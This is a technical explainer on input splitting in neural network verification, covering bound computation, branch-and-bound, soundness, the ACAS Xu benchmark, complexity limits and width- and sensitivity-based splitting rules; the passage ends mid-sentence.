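# Input splitting in neural network verification and how the choice of split affects running time

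## How a verifier proves a property by cutting up the input region

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given region. Input splitting is one of the main techniques for doing this. The verifier, the program that attempts the proof, first computes a guaranteed bound on the network's output over the whole region. If this bound is too loose to show whether the requirement holds, the verifier cuts the region in two and computes a bound for each part. It keeps cutting the undecided parts until it has proved the requirement on every part or found an input that violates it. Researchers have used input splitting on networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and on learned controllers whose stability must be guaranteed.

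### The question

Most requirements can be written as a single inequality, f(x) > 0, where f(x) is a number computed from the network's inputs x and the inequality holds when the network behaves as required. For an image classifier that should keep its label when the image changes slightly, f is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The region is a box in which each input i ranges from a lower limit l_i to an upper limit u_i, and the box's width along that input is u_i − l_i. The property to prove is that the inequality holds for every x in the box, which means that the minimum of f on the box is positive. The margin is the distance from that minimum to zero.

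Running the network on sample points can refute such a property, since one point with f(x) ≤ 0 is enough, but it cannot prove the property, because a box holds infinitely many points and any untested one could be a violation. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier of that name, gives the example of an aircraft collision avoidance system. Earlier certification methods tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which does not rule out a faulty output elsewhere in the continuous input space.

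A directed search for bad inputs does better than random sampling but can also miss them. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with a total of 206 wrong answers planted at known points. One part of the training objective made the network give the wrong answer at each planted point, but only by a small margin. The other part trained it to answer correctly at points that an attack (a search that follows the gradient of f downhill) had recently found. They then removed every case in which a stronger attack still found a wrong answer. The remaining properties are false but pass the usual tests.

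*Reluplex* proves, by encoding logical satisfiability problems as networks, that the question is NP-complete for the common type of network described below, so no known method answers it exactly and quickly in every case. Verifiers therefore compute a lower bound, a number that f provably never falls below. If this bound is already positive, the property is proved.

### Two ways to compute a bound

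Each layer of a ReLU network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and adds constants, ẑ = Wz + b. Every layer except the last then replaces negative results with zero, z = max(ẑ, 0). This function is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each component of a layer is a neuron, which is active when its input ẑ is positive and inactive when ẑ is negative.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, worked through a network small enough to compute by hand. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruding aircraft and the angle y of its approach, and its output is a steering angle:

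g(x, y) = ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y)

The steering angle g must not exceed 20 when x is in [4, 6] and y is in [1, 5]. In the form above, f = 20 − g, and f = 0 is acceptable here.

Interval arithmetic propagates the bounds of the box through the network one operation at a time. The sum 2x + 3y lies between 11 and 27, and x + y lies between 5 and 11. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The output, which is their difference, is then at least 11 − 11 = 0 and at most 27 − 5 = 22. This upper bound is more than 20, so it doesn't settle whether the property holds. The output can never reach 22, because the first neuron reaches 27 only at x = 6, y = 5, and the second falls to 5 only at x = 4, y = 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently, a weakness known as the dependency problem.

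Linear bound propagation keeps the formulas and inserts numbers only at the end. Since both neurons are active on the whole box, g = (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16. The lower bound on f has the form a·x + b, and here it is f ≥ −x − 2y + 20. The verifier can find the lowest value of such an expression on a box without a search, by setting each input to its lower limit where its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit where it is negative. Here the lowest value is 4, so the property holds.

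This was easy because neither neuron had to be approximated. Now let y range over [−4, 0] instead, and let the requirement be g > −3, so that f = g + 3. The second neuron's input x + y lies in [0, 6], so the neuron still passes its input on unchanged. The first neuron's input 2x + 3y lies in [−4, 12]. Because this input can be negative or positive, the neuron is unstable, and no single straight line describes its output over the whole box.

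The remedy is to enclose the ReLU between two lines. For an unstable neuron whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0:

- the lower line is αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1;
- the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which runs through the two end points (l, 0) and (u, u).

Such a pair of limits is called a relaxation. A stable neuron doesn't need one, because its output is exactly 0 if u ≤ 0 and exactly z if l ≥ 0. For the neuron with input in [−4, 12], the upper line is ¾(z + 4). It is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the line's value is 3 and the ReLU's is 0.

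A lower bound on f uses the lower line here, because the first neuron enters g with a plus sign. The choice of α matters a good deal:

| Lower line | Resulting bound on f | Its lowest value on the box |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | −x − y + 3 | −3 |
| α = 1 | x + 2y + 3 | −1 |
| α = ½ | ½y + 3 | 1 |

The true minimum of f on this box is 1, at x = 6, y = −4. The relaxation error, the gap between the computed bound and this minimum, is 4 with the first line, 2 with the second and 0 with the third. Only the third line proves the property. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of −3. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of these lines by gradient ascent, according to its developers' description in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In larger networks, some error usually remains even with the best slopes.

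In a deep network, the verifier calculates the bound backward from the output, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. The verifier replaces each neuron by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. This leaves a linear expression in the neurons' inputs, which are weighted sums of the layer before, so one matrix multiplication expresses the bound in terms of that layer. Repeating this down to the first layer yields f(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in the box. Each relaxation needs the limits l and u of its neuron. Of the simple ways to get them, running the same procedure on the part of the network that ends at that neuron gives the tightest limits. A single backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

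### The loop

When the bound on the whole box is not positive, there are two possibilities: the property is false, or the bound is too loose. The verifier cannot tell which, so it looks for a counterexample and, if it finds none, splits the box. In outline:

```
work list ← the whole box
while the work list is not empty:
    if the time limit has passed: return "unknown"
    take a box B from the work list
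    compute a lower bound L of f on B
    if L > 0: discard B as proved, and continue
    look for a point x in B with f(x) ≤ 0
    if there is one: return "violated", together with x
    choose an input i and cut B at the middle of [l_i, u_i]
    put both halves on the work list
return "proved"
```

This is a form of branch-and-bound, a general optimization method. Each box that the verifier bounds is a subproblem, and the boxes form a tree in which every split adds two children. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a subproblem more broadly, as part of the input region plus a set of neurons whose states are fixed. That definition also covers neuron splitting, which divides the problem into the cases where a chosen neuron is active or inactive.

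Verifiers differ in how thoroughly they search for counterexamples. ReluVal, by Wang and colleagues, by default evaluates the network at the midpoint of each undecided box. The pipeline that Li and colleagues describe first runs a gradient search from many starting points, then computes bounds once over the whole region, and only then enters the splitting loop, where it also searches inside the smaller boxes. This order makes sense because the first two steps are fast and settle many properties. Branch-and-bound is the current standard for the rest. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of the 2026 competition again combined it with linear bound propagation on graphics processors.

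On the tiny network, interval arithmetic over the original box gives the output range [0, 22], which exceeds the limit of 20. Cutting the box at y = 3 gives the ranges [2, 16] and [6, 20], so the limit holds on both halves and the proof is complete. Cutting at x = 5 instead gives [1, 20] and [2, 21], and the second half stays undecided because its upper bound is above 20.

### Why the answer "proved" can be trusted

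A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a property that has a counterexample. The loop is sound because each bound holds at every point of its box, and the two halves of a split box together cover the box. The bounds hold because every line used to compute them lies on the correct side of the function it replaces. When the work list is empty, every point of the original region therefore lies in some discarded box, and f is positive throughout those boxes. Soundness doesn't depend on the quality of the relaxation or on the splitting rule (the procedure that picks the input to cut), so a bad rule can make the verifier slower but can't make it prove a false property.

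The argument assumes exact arithmetic and a correct program. Computers round, and rounding errors can accumulate through a network's many multiplications. Wang and colleagues round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the computed range still contains the true one. They also found that some counterexamples reported by Reluplex were artefacts of rounding. Rounding also affects the network when it runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic they run on and change their output accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Because these networks were deliberately hostile, the result is little evidence of how often an ordinary network would behave differently from its proof, but a proof about exact arithmetic does not necessarily hold for the deployed program.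 Some verifiers account for the network's rounding, according to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), though most robustness verifiers assume real arithmetic.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Zhou and colleagues used their planted counterexamples to find bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Among those eight, the number of such answers ranged from one for α,β-CROWN, the winner, to 955 for an early prototype.

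### Why smaller boxes help, and when the loop fails to end

Splitting tightens bounds for two reasons. The first applies to any network of this kind, even with plain interval arithmetic. Wang and colleagues prove that the range computed for part of a box always lies inside the range computed for the whole box. They also prove that if the box has width w and the verifier cuts every input into N equal parts, the computed output range exceeds the true one by at most 2Lw/N, where L limits how fast the computed range can grow with the width of the box. Doubling N halves this maximum error but creates many more boxes.

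The second reason, which is specific to ReLU networks, is that fewer neurons are unstable on a smaller box. For example, the neuron with input 2x + 3y is unstable on the box where y runs from −4 to 0. If the verifier cuts y at −2, the neuron's input lies in [2, 12] on the upper half, so the neuron is stable there and needs no relaxation. On the lower half its input lies in [−4, 6], so it remains unstable, but the largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU drops from 3 to 2.4. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that tighter input limits lead directly to tighter limits in every layer, whereas fixing the state of one neuron may not tighten the limits in the layers before it. Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* that once every neuron is stable on a box, the network is a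 single linear function plus a constant there, so the bound is exact.

Whether the loop ends depends on the margin. Suppose the property is true with margin m. By the inequality above, once every input's range is cut into more than 2Lw/m parts, the error is smaller than m and every box passes. This takes finitely many splits, provided the splitting rule keeps returning to every input. Now suppose f is negative somewhere in the region. Since f is continuous, it is also negative on a neighbourhood of that point. Some box eventually fits inside this neighbourhood, and any test point in that box is a counterexample. The verifier finds it as long as the search order does not postpone that box forever.

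Input splitting can run forever when the property fails at only one point. For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x − ⅓) + ReLU(⅓ − x) on [0, 1], which is the distance from x to ⅓. The property f(x) > 0 fails only at x = ⅓. Repeated halving never places a midpoint or an edge at ⅓, so midpoint tests miss it, and the box containing ⅓ never gets a positive lower bound because f is zero there. Neuron splitting does not have this problem, since a network has only finitely many combinations of active and inactive neurons.

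A minimum of exactly zero is rare in practice, but a very small margin m is nearly as bad, because the required number of parts grows as 1/m. This is why the loop has a time limit and a third possible answer, "unknown", which does not indicate whether the property is true.

### The ACAS Xu benchmark

Much of the evidence on input splitting comes from problems based on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues horizontal turn advisories. According to *Reluplex*, development had centred on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Its size was a concern for certified avionics hardware, so researchers replaced it with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

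Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle at which it appears, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons follow. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one 3 degrees. The lowest score is the best and determines the advisory. *Reluplex* also defined the ten properties that later work has kept using:

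| Property | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1500 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst option |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | "Clear of conflict" is not the best option |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower | "Clear of conflict" is not the best option |
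| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right is best |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" is best |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn is best |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left is best |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left is best |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" is best |

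Property 1, for example, defines a box in which the distance is at least 55,948 feet, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second, and the two angles may take any value. The function is f = 1500 minus the score for "clear of conflict". The box is wide in some inputs and narrow in others. Input splitting suits this problem far better than it would suit an image with thousands of pixels, because there are only five inputs to cut.

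Not all the properties are true. Reluplex found counterexamples to property 2 on 35 networks and to property 8 on the one network it concerns. It took about four and a half days in total to check property 1 on 41 networks, and timed out on the other four. ReluVal, which splits inputs, was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, and within 4 hours it proved a property that Reluplex had not proved after more than 5 days.

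The competition now tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, which makes 186 instances, and allows 116 seconds for each. On the first fourteen instances in the results of Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN took between 1.5 and 2.4 seconds. Running times on this benchmark are therefore comparable only between tools from the same period on similar hardware, and the number of subproblems is often more informative about a splitting rule.

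## Why the choice of split largely decides the running time

On the steering-angle network above, cutting the box along y finished the proof, but cutting it along x did not. In a larger problem, the verifier has to choose a cut for every undecided box, and an unhelpful cut replaces one box with two that are each about as hard to verify. Rubies-Royo and colleagues therefore argue that the number of splits largely determines how efficient input splitting is. How true this is depends on what else the verifier spends time on.

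### What a proof costs

A rough formula for the running time is

running time ≈ N × (cost of bounding a subproblem + cost of choosing its split) / P

where N is the number of subproblems and P is the number that the hardware processes at once. The verifier starts with one box and each split adds two, so a proof with S splits takes N = 2S + 1 subproblems. Of these, S + 1 pass and need no further split. If a bound costs b and choosing a split costs s, the total work is therefore (2S + 1)b + S·s.

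Now suppose that a more expensive rule spends s′ on each choice and finishes with S′ splits. With the same bounds and the same hardware, it is faster when

S′/S < (2b + s)/(2b + s′).

A trial rule computes the full bound for both halves along every input and keeps the best pair. With n inputs, it computes 2n bounds per split. The verifier needs two of these anyway, so s′ = 2(n − 1)b. Compared with a rule that takes no time to choose a split, the right-hand side is 1/n. For ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, the trial rule therefore saves time only if it reduces the number of splits to less than a fifth.

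Faster trial bounds make a large difference. If each one takes a hundredth of the time of a full bound, the rule breaks even on five inputs when it saves about 5% of the splits. On an image with 784 pixels, it would have to save about 89%, because it still tries every input. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* describes a rule of this type, which uses fast bounds for the trials and a linear program (an optimization problem with only linear constraints) for the final bound. According to the paper, the time needed to choose a split grows at least linearly with the number of inputs, which makes the rule infeasible when there are very many.

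Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared a splitting rule based on gradients with one that uses sensitivity information from the linear programs, and their measurements show how closely time follows the number of boxes. On ACAS Xu property 3, the second rule reduced the number of boxes to 35% and the time to 36%, so choosing splits this way added almost no time per box. On property 2, the boxes fell to 69% but the time only to 87%, so each box took about a quarter longer. On property 8, the second rule was worse, needing 245 boxes instead of 95 and 22% more time. The average box there took less than half as long, so the time per box isn't constant either. Since property 8 is false and the search stops at the first counterexample, the number of boxes also depends on which ones the verifier happened to examine first.

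Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) note in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* that an ideal splitting procedure minimizes total bounding time, which the number of subproblems often approximates well. Their verifier splits neurons, and the time a split takes can vary considerably from one neuron to another, so they adjust each split's expected improvement for the time they expect it to take. I expect this adjustment to matter less for input splitting, since a cut along any input changes the bounds on neurons throughout the network.

 

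In small cases, parallel hardware weakens the link between the number of boxes and the running time. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor, so saving a few dozen boxes may hardly change the time.

### An input that has no effect

A small example shows how much a poor choice can cost. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − x₁ + 0.5

with x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−12, 12]. The second input does not appear in the formula, but the verifier receives it as part of the box. The true minimum of f is 0.5, which f takes at every x₁ ≥ 0, so the property f > 0 holds with a margin of 0.5.

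Suppose the verifier always uses the lower line with slope 0 for an unstable ReLU. On the whole box this gives f ≥ −x₁ + 0.5. The lowest value of this bound is −0.5, at x₁ = 1, so the verifier has to split. If it cuts x₁ at 0, the neuron is inactive on the left half, where f = −x₁ + 0.5 ≥ 0.5, and active on the right half, where f = 0.5. Both halves pass, and the proof takes 3 subproblems.

A rule that always halves the widest input starts with x₂, whose width is 24. The bound on both halves is still −0.5, because x₂ has no effect on it. The rule continues through widths 12, 6 and 3 until x₂ has width 1.5 and x₁, with width 2, is finally the widest. By then the verifier has bounded 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 boxes and proved nothing. It must cut each of the last 16 along x₁, which adds 32 boxes and brings the total to 63. Every further unused input of the same width adds four more rounds of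 halving, so k unused inputs lead to 2^(4k+2) − 1 subproblems:

| Unused inputs | Cutting x₁ first | Always cutting the widest input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 63 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,023 |
| 5 | 3 | 4,194,303 |

The bounding method and the property are the same in both columns. An input with no effect on f is an extreme case, but splitting an input with a weak effect is wasteful in much the same way.

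A better bound can make the choice of split irrelevant. With slope 1 for the lower line, f ≥ x₁ − x₁ + 0.5 = 0.5 on the whole box, so the verifier needs no split. But finding that slope takes time. If the search took as long as computing 20 plain bounds, it would be slower than cutting x₁ once and faster than halving the widest input. In general, a tighter bounding method saves time when it reduces the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it increases the time spent on each.

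Ferrari and colleagues deliberately use bounds that take longer to compute so that their verifier needs far fewer subproblems. Relaxations that treat each ReLU separately have limited precision, so the verifier adds constraints that link several neurons. On difficult networks, it raised certified accuracy (the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust) by up to 28% over earlier methods. More precision isn't always worth the extra computation, though. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* found that, depending on the problem, it can be enough to update the neuron limits in only some of the layers after a split.

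### How small the boxes must become

When splitting is unavoidable, the margin determines how finely the input must be split. Suppose the relaxation error on a box is at most C·w^β, where w is the width of the box's widest input and C and β are constants. The exponent β is the convergence order of the bounding method. Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013) define it this way in *The cluster problem revisited* for relaxations in global optimization, the search for the lowest value of a function over a whole region.

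A box certainly passes once this error is below the margin m, so the width has to come down to about

w = (m/C)^(1/β).

If every input has range W, a uniform grid of such boxes contains about (W/w)^n = W^n·(C/m)^(n/β) of them. With W = C = 1 and a margin of 0.01, this gives:

| Inputs | β = 1, w = 0.01 | β = 2, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

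The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) cites this growth, the "curse of dimensionality", as its reason to split neurons instead of inputs. The number of boxes also grows as the margin shrinks. With five inputs and β = 1, halving the margin multiplies the number of boxes by 32.

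The error formula of Wang and colleagues implies that interval arithmetic has order 1. Linear relaxations of smooth activation functions have order 2, because the gap between a smooth curve and a suitable straight line is proportional to the square of the interval's width. ReLU networks fit neither case neatly, because the gap between an unstable ReLU and its upper line shrinks only in proportion to the width, which is order 1, but a box has error only if some neuron's switching boundary crosses it.

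The grid overestimates the number of boxes needed because it cuts all inputs equally finely. If each input i has its own constant Cᵢ, the error is at most C₁w₁ + … + Cₙwₙ, where wᵢ is the box's width along that input. Each box should be as large as possible while keeping this sum below m. For a fixed sum, the product of the widths is largest when all the terms Cᵢwᵢ are equal. An input needs no cut if its entire range contributes less than an equal share of the sum.

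For example, take two inputs of range 1 with C₁ = 10, C₂ = 0.1 and m = 0.2. Splitting both inputs into pieces of equal width requires about 2,550 boxes, while splitting only the first requires about 100. The choice of which input to split should therefore depend on each input's width multiplied by its effect on the error, rather than on width alone.

### Why small boxes gather in one place

A splitting verifier also saves work by using boxes of different sizes. Where f is large, even a loose lower bound is positive, so the verifier can accept a big box. It needs small boxes where f is close to zero, so most of the subproblems can end up in a small part of the region.

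Researchers in global optimization met this effect decades ago. Their algorithms look for the minimum of a function to within a tolerance ε and discard a box when its lower bound exceeds the best value found so far. Near the minimum, the function's values are barely above the best one, so the algorithm keeps splitting boxes it cannot discard. Du and Kearfott, in *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*, named the effect and analysed it for functions of several inputs. A verifier compares its bounds with zero instead of the best value found, so the margin corresponds to the tolerance.

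The convergence order decides how bad the cluster is. Suppose that near its minimum f looks like a bowl, f ≈ m + ½λd², where d is the distance from the minimum and λ the curvature. The values below 2m lie within a distance of √(2m/λ), and the boxes there need a width of about (m/C)^(1/β). Dividing the first length by the second gives the number of boxes along one input, up to a constant factor:

- for β = 1 it is C·√(2/(λm)), which grows as the margin shrinks;
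- for β = 2 it is √(2C/λ), which does not depend on the margin.

With n inputs, the number of boxes in the cluster is this number to the power n. For β = 1 and five inputs, a margin 100 times smaller means 100,000 times as many boxes, compared with 10¹⁰ times as many for the uniform grid. For β = 2 the cluster stays the same size, but the verifier also needs boxes in the rings around it, where f lies between 2m and 4m, between 4m and 8m, and so on. Each ring takes a similar number of boxes, and halving the margin adds one more ring. This agrees with the general result in *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (Dym, 2020) that the amount of computation grows as a power of 1/ε for order 1, but usually only as log(1/ε) for order 2.

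Du and Kearfott tested the prediction on the function (x₁ + 1)² + (x₂ − 1)², always halving the widest side and stopping when all boxes were smaller than a given width. With first-order bounds, 119 boxes remained at a stopping width of 0.1. Halving the stopping width three times left 236, 467 and 927 boxes, close to the doubling that the theory predicts for two inputs, but a fourth halving left only 1,057. With second-order bounds, between 11 and 14 boxes remained at every stopping width.

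The constant C also matters. According to Kannan and Barton, Neumaier had found that even second-order bounds might leave an exponential number of boxes in the worst case. Wechsung and colleagues showed that this depends on how C compares with λ in the direction where the bowl is flattest. If C is at most λ/8, a single box covers the cluster. If C is larger but at most λ/4, the limit is 1 + 2n boxes, or 11 for five inputs. Above 9λ/4, their limit grows exponentially with n. These figures assume that the minimum lies at the centre of a box. If it lies on a corner, up to 2ⁿ boxes share it. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017), a survey, also recommends tighter relaxations as a remedy for clustering.

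This theory assumes a smooth, curved minimum, which a ReLU network doesn't have. Its output consists of linear pieces, so f may rise from its minimum at a constant slope g. In that case, f stays below 2m only within a distance of m/g from the minimum, and the number of boxes along one input is about C/g, regardless of the margin. Alternatively, f may be nearly constant over a long stretch just above zero. If switching boundaries cross that stretch, the verifier needs small boxes along all of them. The formulas for smooth functions therefore don't apply directly, but the work still depends on the size of the part of the region where f is near zero, relative to the boxes that can pass there.

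### What no splitting rule can guarantee

Better rules and tighter bounds reduce the number of subproblems on many problems, but the NP-completeness of ReLU verification is strong reason to think that no efficient rule keeps that number small on all of them. *Reluplex* presented a proof of NP-completeness, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in it.

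A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the question is whether a violating input exists. The original argument used the violating input itself as the certificate, without showing that such an input can always be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which neurons are active. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can quickly determine whether a violation exists. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit.

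To be NP-complete, the problem must also be at least as hard as every other problem in NP. *Reluplex* uses an encoding in which numbers represent true and false to prove this. Because the inputs are real numbers, the encoding must rule out solutions that correspond to neither, which the original construction did not do correctly. The corrected result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) strengthened this result by showing that, for such networks, proving that the output stays below a threshold is hard for any fixed threshold and any fixed type of input region that contains an open set, such as a box.

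Suppose a splitting rule chose each cut in polynomial time and always finished after polynomially many subproblems. Since a linear relaxation bounds each box in polynomial time, the whole verifier would run in polynomial time, and P would equal NP, which most computer scientists consider false. If P and NP differ, every rule that chooses cuts in polynomial time needs more than polynomially many subproblems on some networks. Spending more time on each choice doesn't remove the difficulty, since it only shifts the running time from solving subproblems to choosing splits.

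Even with the best possible splits, some true properties would probably need trees larger than polynomial size. A finished tree of boxes is a proof that anyone can check by recomputing the bounds, so if every true property had a tree of polynomial size, every true property would have a short proof. NP would then equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, and most researchers doubt that the two are equal.

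Finding the best single cut can also be hard. In *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) considered a family of two-part partitions based on the network's neurons. They proved that finding the one that minimizes the error of a linear programming relaxation is NP-hard. The result does not apply to halving a box along one of its n inputs. In that case, trying all n cuts finds the one with the best immediate bounds, though that cut may not lead to the smallest tree.

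Verification is easier when a network has few inputs, but only to a degree. A ReLU network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. An algorithm can check them one by one, which takes polynomial time for fixed d and ℓ. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this enumeration is essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems require exponential time. Under this assumption, the exponent in the running time has to grow with the number of inputs, even for a network with a single hidden layer.

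We can infer little about a particular network from these worst-case results. For an ACAS Xu network the formula gives 50^(6·5), or about 10⁵¹, linear pieces, yet α,β-CROWN solved many of these instances in about two seconds each. A verifier does not have to check the pieces one by one, because a single positive bound proves the property for all the pieces in a box.

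## Rules based on width and sensitivity

The best split removes the most relaxation error from the boxes that still need it, but a verifier can find this split only by computing new bounds for each candidate. Rules that need less computation score each input by the width of the box along it, or by that width multiplied by an estimate of how strongly f depends on the input. They then halve the box along the input with the highest score.

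### Halving the widest input

The simplest rule, which Li and colleagues call naive branching, picks the input with the largest uᵢ − lᵢ and cuts its interval at the midpoint. It needs only the limits of the box and a comparison of n numbers. According to Durand (2025) in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, the rule is based on the idea that an input with a larger interval should have more influence on the output. That is often wrong, but choosing the input at random was significantly worse in his experiments.

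The largest-width rule always halves the widest input, so it keeps splitting every input. A verifier with interval bounds therefore finishes whenever the margin is positive, as explained earlier. Some of the more refined rules lack this guarantee.

The weakness of always splitting the widest input is that widths depend on units. Suppose a collision avoidance network took distances in feet and angles in radians. An angle that covers the full circle has width 6.3, so the rule would keep halving the distance until its range was about six feet before it cut any angle. If distances were in miles, it would cut the angles much sooner. Networks usually take rescaled inputs, which avoids such extremes, but the scaling still affects the order of the cuts.

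Multiplying the width by a sensitivity removes this dependence on units. If an input is measured in a unit ten times smaller, its width is ten times larger and the slope of f along that input is ten times smaller, so the product stays the same.

### The smear rule

ReluVal takes its sensitivity from the gradient. For each input it computes Uᵢ, a number that |∂f/∂xᵢ| never exceeds on the box, and it halves the input with the largest

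sᵢ = Uᵢ · (uᵢ − lᵢ).

This score is called the input's smear. Wang and colleagues took it from interval methods for solving equations and for global optimization. They cite a book by Kearfott and a 1990 software package by Kearfott and Novoa that combines an interval version of Newton's method with bisection.

One justification for the score is based on how much f can vary over the box. The values of f at any two points in the box differ by at most U₁w₁ + … + Uₙwₙ, where wᵢ is the width along input i. Halving input k lowers this limit by Uₖwₖ/2 on both halves, so the smear rule makes the cut that lowers it most. However, verification requires a higher minimum, and narrowing the range does not always raise the minimum. If f rises steadily along an input, cutting that input narrows the range on both halves, but the half at the low end still contains the original minimum.

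ReluVal finds Uᵢ with a pass backward through the layers. A ReLU has slope 0 when it is inactive and slope 1 when it is active, so the gradient at any one point is a product of weight matrices in which the inactive neurons contribute nothing. On a box, ReluVal gives each neuron an interval of slopes, based on the limits it has already computed for the neuron's input:

- [0, 0] if the neuron is inactive on the whole box;
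- [1, 1] if it is active on the whole box;
- [0, 1] if it is unstable.

The pass starts with the output weights. In each layer it multiplies every neuron's gradient interval by the neuron's slope interval and then applies the layer's weights, swapping the ends of an interval wherever a weight is negative. At the first layer this yields, for each input xᵢ, an interval that contains ∂f/∂xᵢ throughout the box. Uᵢ is the larger of the absolute values of that interval's two ends.

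Take the steering-angle network again, with f = ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y) + 3, x in [4, 6] and y in [−4, 0]. The first neuron is unstable and the second is active, so

∂f/∂x lies in 2·[0, 1] − 1 = [−1, 1],
∂f/∂y lies in 3·[0, 1] − 1 = [−1, 2].

This gives U = 1 for x and U = 2 for y. The widths are 2 and 4, so the smears are 2 and 8, and ReluVal would cut y.

In larger networks Uᵢ can be far too high, because the backward pass treats the unstable neurons as independent. Suppose ten unstable neurons feed the output, and when active, five of them add 1 to the gradient and five subtract 1. The computed interval is [−5, 5], but the gradient reaches 5 only where the first five neurons are active and the other five are inactive, and the box may contain no such point. These overestimates compound from layer to layer. Rubies-Royo and colleagues add that the gradient may reach Uᵢ in only a tiny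 part of the box. For example, on [0, 1], 100·ReLU(x − 0.99) has a smear of 100 but varies by only 1, while 10x has a smear of 10 and varies by 10.

In the description of ReluVal, the formula in the text uses the absolute value of the gradient, but the pseudocode multiplies the width by only the upper end of the gradient interval. Under the pseudocode, an input with gradients in [−5, 0.1] would score as if f hardly depended on it. Inputs whose gradient is negative everywhere would score even lower, but ReluVal treats those separately. If f only rises or only falls along an input, its extreme values lie at the ends of that input's interval, so ReluVal replaces the interval with its two end points and never has to split it.

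The smear rule reduced the average depth of ReluVal's search tree by about 11% and the running time by up to 96% compared with splitting the inputs in sequence. Running time can fall much more than depth because each extra level can double the number of boxes. Checking for inputs along which f only rises or only falls reduced the running time by 17% on average. Splitting in sequence is a weak baseline because it uses neither the widths nor the network. These results therefore don't show how much the smear rule improves on halving the widest input.

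### Reusing the linear bound

A verifier that uses linear bound propagation already has a measure of sensitivity, namely the coefficients aᵢ of its bound f(x) ≥ a·x + b. The rule that Li and colleagues call "smart branching", a name that older work uses for trial splits, halves the input with the largest

|aᵢ| · (uᵢ − lᵢ).

The coefficients come with the bound, so the rule costs only n multiplications and a comparison.

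To see what this score measures, suppose the verifier halves input k, with aₖ positive, and keeps the same linear bound. That bound is lowest at xₖ = lₖ, which the lower half still contains, so the lowest value there doesn't change. On the upper half, xₖ cannot fall below the midpoint, which is wₖ/2 above lₖ, so the lowest value rises by aₖwₖ/2. If aₖ is negative, the halves swap roles. If L is the bound on the whole box, the two halves therefore have the bounds

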